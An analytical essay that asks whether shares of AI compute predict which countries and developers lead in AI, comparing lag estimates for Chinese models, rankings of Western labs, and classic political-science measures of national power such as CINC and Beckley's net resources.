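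Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers would suffer if they were completely cut off from distilling American models. Anthropic says that these developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because they distil, "they can never get ahead of us". Interconnects argues that a student model can overtake its teacher, citing Claude Sonnet, which was once better than the larger Claude Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well. Interconnected expects only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent developers more than large companies. It rates Xiaomi's data on how people use its devices, and ByteDance's video data, at least as highly as Apple's or Google's.

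The campaigns continued for months after Anthropic's first disclosure, so nobody has yet seen what a complete cut-off would do. Interconnects doubts that one is possible and thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect. Anthropic, which supports such restrictions, argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. If so, a developer needs a fair amount of its own compute to make much use of a rival's data.

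## Does compute share predict who leads in practice?

Compute share correctly predicts that American AI models are better than Chinese ones, but it overstates the gap. It also gets the direction of change wrong, since China's share fell while its models were catching up. The results are more mixed for comparisons between individual developers.

### The lag in months

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag on a given day is the time since the best American score was last at or below that day's best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. The lag was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

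The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got a similar result when it ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, putting the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. In three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but both scored close to 100 percent. DeepSeek's model scored 32 percent on a hacking benchmark, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5, and 44 percent on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly 13 times those of DeepSeek's model.

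Some businesses report the same pattern. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how firms use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about three-quarters of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost, while American models are still better at the most complex ones.

### How 2.7 percent can be five months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict these estimates. Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by only 2.7 percent. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes the Stanford researchers' conclusion that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

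The points are ratings from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. As with chess ratings, the starting value is arbitrary and only the differences between ratings matter. A lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means people prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would increase the lead to more than 8 percent without changing how often people prefer the leader's answer.

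In Stanford's figures, DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points in February 2025 and trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 percent, or about 6 points. Over the year, the American lead grew to about 40 points, or 2.7 percent. An analyst can convert that lead into months using the rate of progress. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the American rating rose about 97 points in 13 months, and at that pace a gain of 40 points takes about five months.

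A short lag in time can still be a large gap in capability scores. The four-month lag of open-weight models since January 2026 amounts to an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, many people concluded that China had caught up with the US in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of building web pages.

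In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, using a preliminary score. The results differ partly because 58 percent of the Intelligence Index consisted of agent tests and short coding tasks, at which K3 was especially good. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

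K3 was also much weaker at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in web browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, and the best models did so about 20 times. A government worried about cyberattacks would therefore see a large American lead, while a company that builds websites might see none.

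These lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it by March 2027. That forward lag of 11 months is twice the backward one. The forward lag is more relevant to power because it measures how long a rival has to do without the leader's best ability, but it depends on a forecast.

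Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, narrowed the gap again in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists its Intelligence Index score as 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) notes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that this would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By early December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026), which also reports that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of one American closed model within 93 days.

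| Measure | Date | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Arena ratings | March 2026 | 2.7 percent, or about 5 months |
| CAISI's tests | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 3 points |
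| Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 11 to 12 points |

The last two rows show why a gap measured on the day of a release can mislead. Developers release their best models every few months, so a follower looks closest just after its own release and furthest behind just after the leader's. Averages over a longer period, such as Epoch AI's figure of seven months, are more reliable.

### A falling share and a shrinking lag

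In spring 2026, Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations. Their article, available in Chinese translation as 虎嗅网's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), estimates that the American AI industry had three times as much usable compute as China's in 2023 and almost eight times as much by early 2026. China's share of the two countries' total therefore fell from 25 percent to about 11 percent.

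If the lag depended only on this ratio, it would have grown. At the growth rate of effective compute used earlier, 13.5-fold a year, a threefold advantage gives a lead of about 5 months and an eightfold advantage about 10. Instead, the lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to an estimated eight months or less in 2026. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes the same point with a larger drop, from 12–14 months to two or three, while the United States was tightening its controls on chip exports.

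This is good evidence that compute share can miss the direction of change over two or three years. It doesn't show that the controls had no effect, since the lag might have shrunk faster without them. Part of the early lag may also have come from Chinese developers starting later. The trend could still reverse. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and named export controls as one cause.

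### Five Western developers

The table compares the compute that five developers used at the end of 2025 with the best ECI score among each developer's public models by May 2026.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Best model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
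| Meta | 996,000 | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Grok 4 | 147.4 |

The five developers rank in the same order by compute and by model quality, so the rank correlation is 1, the highest possible value. Because five companies can be ordered in 120 ways, a perfect match would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

The match is much less impressive than it looks. Google, Anthropic and Meta are within 1.5 points of one another, and Epoch AI's interval for Claude Opus 4.7 runs from 153 to 164, which covers the scores of all the others except Grok 4. Small revisions can also change the order. Epoch AI's earlier scores put Google's Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but its later scores put GPT-5.2 ahead. SpaceXAI's score is out of date because it is for Grok 4, which dates from July 2025.

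The table also includes only public models. Anthropic had already given Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161, with an interval of 158 to 166. Counting it would probably put Anthropic first. By October, Anthropic was also first among public models on the Intelligence Index. If Anthropic were first and the other four kept their order, compute would rank eight of the ten pairs correctly, giving a correlation of 0.7. A random order would do at least that well about 12 percent of the time.

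Revenue matches compute less well, though not every company can be ranked by AI revenue because Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. OpenAI's was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Unless OpenAI's revenue more than doubled in those five months, Anthropic had overtaken it with two-thirds as much compute.

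Epoch AI also chose these five developers because they probably have the most compute, so they aren't a random sample. It says it doesn't know much about Microsoft's and Amazon's own frontier projects, which could also have a lot of compute. Adding a company with many chips and no leading model would weaken the match between compute and leadership. Five cases can't show how often compute share would rank developers correctly. At most, they suggest that it can identify a group of likely leaders, but not which of them leads.

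### ByteDance and DeepSeek

ByteDance, which owns the chatbot Doubao, has computing power equivalent to an estimated 350,000 Nvidia B300 chips, and DeepSeek has the equivalent of an estimated 35,000. A B300 counts as roughly two and a half H100s, so DeepSeek would have about one-twentieth of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025, the same fraction that Liang Wenfeng gave for the American leaders.

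ByteDance seems to be about three months ahead of DeepSeek, roughly the lead that a twofold advantage in compute would give. CAISI found DeepSeek eight months behind the American frontier, and Stanford's figures imply that ByteDance was about five months behind it, though the two estimates come from different tests. At the growth rate used above, a tenfold advantage should put ByteDance about 11 months ahead of DeepSeek, and so three months ahead of the American frontier, which contradicts Stanford's figures.

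One likely reason is that ByteDance needs many of its chips to serve customers. Azhar and Petrovic report that Doubao alone has 100 million daily users. If ByteDance used 80 percent of its chips for inference and DeepSeek used 20 percent, ByteDance would have 70,000 left for research and training and DeepSeek would have 28,000. At that ratio of 2.5 to 1, the expected lead would fall to about four months. These percentages are illustrative, but a difference like this could account for most of the missing lead.

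ByteDance's extra chips may still give it power because they let it reach far more people. Compute share might therefore be a reasonable guide to which of the two has more influence over Chinese consumers, even though it exaggerates the difference between their models.

ByteDance isn't clearly the best AI developer in China, though Azhar and Petrovic describe its compute, money and reach as unmatched there. The Chinese models that challenged the American leaders in July and October came from Moonshot, so a prediction based on compute share would have picked the wrong company.

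### Explaining the short lag

Logarithmic returns probably explain most of why a compute gap of about tenfold corresponds to a lag of only about seven months. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, a 4.6-fold advantage would produce a seven-month lag. Most counts put the American advantage between 6 to 1 and 14 to 1. That leaves a factor of about three at most for other explanations, and possibly nothing, since one estimate puts the ratio between leading laboratories at only 3.5 to 1.

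Azhar and Petrovic argue for a larger effect, concluding that Chinese developers get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. They estimate that by the end of 2025 China had about as much compute as the United States had two years earlier. They assume that half of it went to inference, so the compute left for training matched the American level of mid-2023. Chinese models should then have been at least two years behind, but DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months and CAISI put it at eight months.

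The calculation has a flawed baseline because it assumes that training methods stay about equally efficient over time. It therefore compares Chinese developers using 2025 methods with American developers using 2023 methods. If everyone's methods improve threefold a year, any developer would get about 16 times as much from its compute after two and a half years, which is more than the estimated gain of 4 to 7 times. The estimate is therefore good evidence that methods have improved, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently than American ones do today.

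Chinese developers have found efficient methods. In May 2024, DeepSeek introduced a way to compress what a model stores about the text it has read, which cut the memory needed to store it by more than 93 percent. Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant Group adopted the method within about a year. Because DeepSeek published it, American developers can use it too, so it better explains why Chinese developers stay close to one another than why China stays close to the United States.

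A comparison of two models from July 2025 suggests that developers can differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 100 times as much compute as Alibaba used for a version of Qwen3 released 16 days later, yet Grok 4 scored only 1.6 points higher. Under the relationship Ho and colleagues found, a hundredfold increase in compute should correspond to about 17 months of progress. But the compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute unusually inefficiently. GPT-5, released a month later, scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute.

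Alibaba's figure might also leave out the compute behind any models it distilled from. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason.

K3.1 Pro is weak evidence against the claim that Chinese progress depends on distillation. 佘 considers it a counterexample because Moonshot released it after American companies had strengthened their defences. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), so it keeps whatever K3 had learned from American models, and it is unclear how well the new defences worked. 佘's better argument is that Moonshot credits K3's improvement to several changes in the model's design, which a developer can't get by collecting a rival's answers.

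Some of the apparent catching up comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's benchmarks it looked about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were private, so a developer couldn't have trained for them. CAISI is an American agency and might prefer to find an American lead, but it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test, which makes it less likely that CAISI ran the model incorrectly.

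DeepSeek may have reported tests of the abilities it cares about most, which could explain the six-month difference without deliberate tuning. Developers can also improve quickly at anything with a public score, and scaling01 gives this as one reason Moonshot and Z.ai have recently gained faster than American companies on the Intelligence Index. Private tests are a better guide to general ability, and they put the lag closer to eight months than to two.

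### Does success bring compute?

Even when successful companies have a large share of compute, they may have acquired much of it after they succeeded. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and most of its big compute deals came afterwards. In April it signed deals with Amazon and Google, each for several gigawatts over the coming years, and added CoreWeave as a supplier. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's later deal to rent Colossus 1 and part of a second SpaceXAI site would cost up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Anthropic's total compute spending was expected to double in one quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion.

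Ranking companies by compute at the end of 2025 would have put Anthropic third and missed its rise. An analyst who checked after the new data centres opened would find that Anthropic had both a large share of compute and a strong position, and might wrongly conclude that the compute had caused the strong position. OpenAI also acquired most of its compute after its early success. It launched ChatGPT in 2022, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and had 17 times as many two years later.

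SpaceXAI built some of the world's largest data centres before it had a leading model, and ended up renting one of them to a more successful competitor. Meta is also buying compute in the hope of catching up, using money from advertising. A large share of compute can therefore reflect success with AI, success in another business, or investors' willingness to take a risk.

Compute still contributes to success. Anthropic had more than a million H100-equivalents before its revenue rose sharply, and Azhar and Petrovic note that Anthropic and Microsoft both say a shortage of compute has cost them considerable revenue. But success also helps companies get more compute, and a single year's figures for five companies can't separate the two effects.

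Reverse causation is less of a problem when comparing countries. China's share is low partly because the United States has restricted chip sales since 2022, not only because Chinese models have sold badly. Every Chinese laboratory that Azhar and Petrovic visited complained of too little compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. The comparison between countries is therefore better evidence than the ranking of American companies. China still lags, which suggests that compute matters, but the lag is short, which suggests that a rival can do a lot with less compute.

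## What do older measures of national power show about counting resources?

Long before AI, political scientists had the same problem with counting a country's soldiers, steel and money, because countries with less of all three sometimes got their way. They have argued since the 1950s over whether counting resources measures power well, and some have tested their counts against two centuries of wars and rivalries.

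### Resources or outcomes

Dahl measured power by how much one actor changes another's behaviour. In 1979 the political scientist David Baldwin argued that, by this measure, nothing is a power resource until the analyst says whose behaviour is at stake and on what issue. He compared resources to a hand of cards, which nobody can call strong without knowing the game. Nuclear-armed bombers, for example, may deter a nuclear attack, but they were no help in quickly rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea seized in 1968.

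Joseph Nye, another political scientist, called the missing step "conversion", which turns potential power, measured in resources, into realised power, measured in the changed behaviour of others. Some countries convert resources better than others, so two countries with equal resources can get very different results. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) uses the term "vehicle fallacy" for confusing resources with the power they may produce.

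Defenders of counting resources reply that outcomes are known only afterwards, too late to be used in a forecast. Outcomes are also hard to interpret. Dahl's definition requires knowing what B would have done if A had not acted, and the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* points out that this is almost impossible when A and B are countries. Reardon (2019), in *Article Review 122*, adds that an analyst would also need to know how much each side cared about the dispute, and even then would have measured power only in that dispute.

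Judging power by outcomes can also give absurd answers. The United States failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, but Kitchen doubts that many people would call it the less powerful country in the 1960s. He treats power as a probability of prevailing, so a single defeat doesn't prove that the loser was less powerful.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Baldwin objects to treating a count of resources as power itself, while defenders of such counts want to use them for prediction. A count can be useful for prediction without defining power, but then analysts have to check how often predictions based on it are right.

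### The Composite Index of National Capability

The most widely used count is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War Project, an academic project that collects data on wars. The latest version, described in *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers every state from 1816 to 2022. The index has six components: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy consumption.

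The index is an average of shares. A state with 300,000 soldiers in a world with 20 million has 1.5 percent of the world's military personnel. The project works out the state's share of each of the other components in the same way, then takes the average:

CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) ÷ 6

Each s is the state's share of one component, and all components have the same weight. In an example from the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), a state with shares of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 7.6 percent gets a score of 3.1 percent.

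CINC has produced some strange rankings. The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) notes that it ranks the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was falling behind in technology. It also puts China close to the United States in the 1980s and ranks India third in the world in 2007, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain.

These errors all occur because most of the components grow with a country's size and none directly measures technology or the quality of government. Population is counted twice, once as total population and once as urban population. According to its documentation, the index also relies on a "sometimes questionable assumption" that equal amounts of a component add equally to every state's capabilities. Counting chips in H100-equivalents relies on the same assumption.

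CINC's creators wanted to measure the main material resources that scholars agreed on, and say they did not set out to build the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war. They deliberately left out political institutions, reasoning that institutions affect how efficiently a state uses its resources but are not material resources themselves. People who use CINC as a measure of power therefore expect more of it than its creators did, and people may do the same with compute share.

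A single bad number can also distort an average of shares. One version of the data listed 15.2 million military personnel for Russia in 2000, when the correct figure was about 1 million. Correcting the error cut Russia's CINC score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05. Compute share has only one component, so averaging with other figures can't reduce the effect of an error in the chip count.

### Beckley's net resources

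Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) is the best-known attempt to fix these problems. Beckley argues that CINC and GDP (the total value of what a country produces) measure gross resources, but that power depends on net resources, or what remains after costs. He subtracts production costs, such as inputs used up and waste created; welfare costs, such as feeding and caring for the population; and security costs, such as keeping order at home and guarding the borders. A country with a billion poor people may produce a lot and use nearly all of it to keep them alive.

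Ideally, an analyst would draw up a balance sheet. The H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's book on American power, quotes his description of listing assets on one side and liabilities on the other, then subtracting. But nobody has the data to do this for many countries over two centuries, so Beckley proposes a shortcut:

net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person

The formula multiplies GDP, which represents the size of a country's economy, by GDP per person, which represents how efficiently the country uses its resources and how much it has to spare. The result equals GDP² ÷ population, so if two countries have equal GDPs and one has four times the population, the more populous one scores a quarter as high.

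This changes the ranking of China and Britain in the nineteenth century. By the historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China's economy in 1870 was about 1.9 times as large as Britain's, but its income per person only about a sixth as high. China's score is therefore 1.9 × 1/6, or roughly a third of Britain's. China ranks ahead of Britain on both GDP and CINC in this period, even though Britain had beaten it in two wars between 1839 and 1860. Beckley found similar results for Japan against China, Germany against Russia before the First World War, and the United States against the Soviet Union.

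He chose those rivalries because gross and net resources gave different answers, so they can't show how often the difference matters. For that, he used a large dataset of wars and lesser military disputes and checked how often the side with the higher score won. Reardon reports the results for disputes:

| Measure | Disputes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| GDP × GDP per person | 70% |
| GDP | 64% |
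| CINC | 64% |

Beckley also replaced GDP or CINC with his own measure in earlier studies to see whether their statistical models would fit the data better. Reardon considers the results of both tests less impressive than the historical cases.

Tossing a coin would predict about half of the disputes correctly, so the gross measures do 14 percentage points better than chance and the net measure does 20 points better. The net measure is a real improvement, but Reardon thinks Beckley goes too far in calling gross measures "logically unsound" and "empirically unreliable", since they predict almost as well as Beckley's net measure. Reardon suspects that the net measure helps mainly with large, poor countries such as China and Russia, which account for many of the disputes where it did better.

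The test may also understate how much resources matter. A weak country has good reason to avoid a dispute it expects to lose, so the most lopsided contests may never appear in the data. In the lopsided contests that do appear, the weaker side may have cared more about winning or had an advantage that GDP doesn't measure.

The formula is a crude substitute for a balance sheet because it doesn't subtract anything. A country that annexed a small region with less than half the country's average income per person would lower its score, even if the region paid more in taxes than it cost to govern. Reardon adds that power depends on more than spare resources. The Soviet Union spent 2 to 3 percent of its GDP on military research but got much less for the money than the United States, which was at least a generation ahead in 15 of the 20 most critical military technologies.

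### Far behind, or strong enough?

Lind accepts Beckley's formula but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. Beckley had written from older data that "China lags far behind the United States". In Lind's update, China's score is 36 percent of America's. Its GDP is 130 percent of America's after adjusting for prices, but its GDP per person is only about 28 percent. Lind argues that the United States is the wrong benchmark for China.

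To find a better one, she took a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 that historians and political scientists largely agree on. She calculated each one's resources as a percentage of the leading state's for each decade. The median great power had 15 percent of the leader's score on Beckley's formula, and the middle half had between 8 and 28 percent. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades even though its GDP peaked at about 44 percent of America's. China's 36 percent is therefore well above what most challengers have had.

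Lind also checked which measures distinguish great powers from other countries. GDP and Beckley's formula did this well, but GDP per person alone did not, partly because a national average hides the best parts of an economy. The Soviet Union, for example, had a low average income but a world-class space programme. Similarly, dividing China's compute equally among its developers would hide how much the government could concentrate in one of them.

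A weakness of her test is that the scholars who drew up the list already knew which countries had large armies and economies, so measures of size unsurprisingly reproduce most of it. The test shows that the measures match expert opinion, which is easier than predicting which countries will get their way.

Lind's range describes whole economies, and nobody has shown that the same percentages of compute would make a country a serious rival. We therefore can't assume that it applies to China's compute, which most estimates put between 7 and 29 percent of America's. But her way of finding a threshold can be used for AI. An analyst would first identify actors that had mounted serious challenges in AI, then calculate their compute as a percentage of the leader's at the time.

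Japan in 1980 shows why passing an economic threshold may not be enough. It had the resources of a great power, with 32 percent of the American score on Beckley's formula, but it chose to spend only 6 percent as much as the United States on its military.

### RAND's layers

*Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (2000), a study by Ashley Tellis and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, tries to measure conversion directly. It divides national power into three layers instead of calculating a single score.

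1. National resources are what a country has to work with, including technology, enterprise, skilled people, capital and raw materials.
2. National performance is how well the state can use those resources. It depends on the pressures the state faces from abroad, its ability to set goals and mobilise society behind them, and the ideas that guide its decisions.
3. Military capability is what comes out. It depends on the budget, people and equipment that the armed forces receive, on how well they turn these into effective units through training, doctrine and organisation, and on which kinds of combat they can then carry out.

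A country's compute belongs in the first layer. Two countries with the same number of chips could differ greatly in the second, for instance if one government can direct its companies' data centres and the other has to persuade their owners. Five private companies own most of America's AI chips, so the American share of world compute may be a poor measure of what the American government can do with those chips.

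The framework is better than CINC at explaining why a well-resourced country fails, but it is much harder to use. Many of its components, such as a state's ability to mobilise society, have no obvious unit of measurement, so analysts could disagree about them. It also treats military strength as the final product of national power, which makes it a poor guide to contests over markets or technical standards. A similar framework for AI would have to put adoption by firms and public agencies in its middle layer.

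### Net compute

Beckley's idea is easier to apply to AI than to countries because a developer's commitments are often in the same unit as its resources. An analyst can't easily subtract the cost of feeding a population from a stock of tanks, but can subtract the chips that serve customers from the total number of chips:

net compute = total compute − compute already committed

Suppose A has 80 chips and must reserve half of them for customers, while B has 20 chips and no customers. That leaves A with 40 chips and B with 20, so A's share falls from 80 percent to 67 percent. As with methods, commitments to customers change the actors' shares only when they take up a larger fraction of one actor's chips than of the other's.

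An analyst can also correct for efficiency, as Beckley tried to do with GDP per person. If B gets twice as much from each chip as A does, B's 20 free chips are worth 40 of A's. That makes the two developers level, which neither correction would have done on its own.

| Situation | A | B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| A reserves half its chips | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| B's methods are also twice as good | 40 | 40 | 50% |

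Gross and net shares can also move in opposite directions. Suppose A, still reserving 40 of its 80 chips, buys 20 more and signs new customers who need 30. Its total rises to 100 chips and its gross share rises to 83 percent. But only 30 of its chips are now free, so if B's methods are no better than A's, A's net share falls from 67 to 60 percent. An analyst who saw only the purchase would conclude that A was pulling ahead in research.

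Subtracting the compute used for inference may matter when comparing the two largest users of compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, OpenAI accounted for 52 percent of the compute that it and Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025, but only about 47 percent when inference is excluded.

What counts as a commitment depends on the question. An analyst studying market power should count the chips that serve customers rather than subtract them. Net compute mostly measures how free a developer is to do something new.

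Some commitments are also firmer than others. A developer may owe a large company a fixed amount of capacity under contract, but could slow down its free service at any time. If A could take back all 40 of its reserved chips in an emergency, its share of the available chips would return to 80 percent, though it would lose customers. A careful analyst would give a range from net compute to total compute.

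A measure of compute should also account for security costs. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. A country that relies on data centres within an enemy's reach has to defend them or keep spare capacity elsewhere. Otherwise, it may have far fewer chips during a war than it had at the last count before the war.

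### Choosing a purpose and checking the result

In a paper published in April 2026, Kitchen is sceptical of any single figure for national power. He argues that there is no common standard for weighing soldiers against money or diplomats, so whoever builds an index has to choose the weights arbitrarily. Some figures also change when the country itself has not. Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 percent overnight in 2014 because statisticians updated how they calculated it, but nobody thought the country had become almost twice as powerful.

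He recommends measuring power separately in each domain, meaning the aspect of others' behaviour that an actor wants to affect. Adding resources together works best where they are similar and can replace one another, and he gives economic, financial and technological questions as examples. This is fairly favourable to compute share. Chips differ from one another much less than soldiers differ from steel, so adding them up makes sense for measuring how much AI work an actor can do, but much less sense for summarising national power.

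Analysts also need to know what kind of advantage matters in the domain. Kitchen asks whether advantage depends on rank, on the size of the gap or on distance from the frontier, and whether the winner takes everything. Rank matters, for example, when a contract is for the best model rather than for any adequate one.

Clancy and Naugle recently applied these ideas to AI. Their proposed measure of a nation's power in AI includes its total computing rate and the number of frontier models it has in the newest generation, in the last three generations and overall. They compare this with air forces, where a small fleet of modern fighters could do well against a larger fleet of old ones. They also propose measuring sovereignty as the fraction of a nation's computing rate that comes from sources it controls. If a country uses 20 chips and another government can cut off eight of them, its score is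 60 percent.

That fraction is partly like a balance sheet, because it separates the compute a country can rely on from the compute it might lose. But Clancy and Naugle describe their measures as notional and have not tested them against outcomes.

A test like Beckley's would begin with a list of contests that have clear winners, such as large contracts for which several developers competed. The analyst would record each side's gross and net compute before the contest and, for each measure, count how often the side with more won. Recording compute beforehand matters because winners can use their new revenue to buy chips.

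The main obstacle is a shortage of cases. Distinguishing a measure that is right 70 percent of the time from one that is right 64 percent of the time would probably take a few hundred independent contests, but only a handful of developers compete at the frontier. Kitchen suggests using simulations, such as war games, to find out what an advantage is worth in practice. The weaker side can look for ways around the advantage, and repeated rounds can show whether the stronger side cares enough to keep using it. The results depend on who plays and what the organisers assume, so simulations are more useful for finding how an advantage in compute might fail than for estimating how often it would.

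## How do institutions turn AI capability into power?

Two countries with equally good AI models can get very different amounts of power from them, because power also depends on how well each country uses the models. Clancy and Naugle's proposed measure of national power largely leaves this factor out, which amounts to assuming that countries with the same number of chips use them equally well.

### Inventing and adopting

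The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that widely adopting general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, has mattered more to states than inventing them. These technologies are useful in most parts of an economy, but their benefits arrive over decades, as ordinary firms learn to use them. A country can therefore invent one and still fall behind a country that adopts it more widely.

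In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its strength in semiconductors and consumer electronics. But American firms adopted computers across more of the economy, and Japan never caught up.

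These cases are good evidence that leading in an important industry doesn't guarantee economic leadership. They are weaker evidence about AI, because there have been few industrial revolutions to study, and because Ding explains economic strength, which is only one source of power over other states.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that adopting a military innovation takes money and organisational change, and that the organisational change is often harder. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the Royal Navy used carriers mainly to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies reorganised around carriers and got much more out of them. An army could repeat the Royal Navy's mistake by using an excellent AI model only to write its usual reports faster.

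Chips limit how much AI work a country can do, as Heim's comparison with virtual employees implies, but its institutions determine how much of that capacity it uses. Suppose A's 80 chips could do 80 units of work a day, but its firms and agencies are willing to hand over only 15. If B's institutions keep all 20 of its chips busy, B gets more done. At present, though, the leading American companies have more demand than they can serve. While that lasts, chips limit these companies more than demand does, and slow adoption elsewhere in the economy doesn't leave their chips idle.

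### Who is adopting AI?

China's government has made AI adoption a priority. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes the government's "AI Plus" programme, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and public services. Chan testified to Congress that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to build human-level AI mattered. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. But Chinese policymakers are also competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics. The Chinese company Unitree reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

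Chan's evidence that the strategy is working comes mostly from models that anyone can download. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The download count leaves out most of the best American models, which their developers don't offer for download, and Chan notes that American companies earn far more from their models. Downloads also give China little power to threaten anyone. If Airbnb runs its own copy of Qwen, Alibaba can't switch it off, though it could stop releasing new versions.

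A government that wants adoption may still struggle to get it. Ding argued in 2023 that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning it ranked much higher in producing new technology than in spreading it through its economy. Chan's testimony is better evidence of Chinese policymakers' goals than of whether they have overcome this problem.

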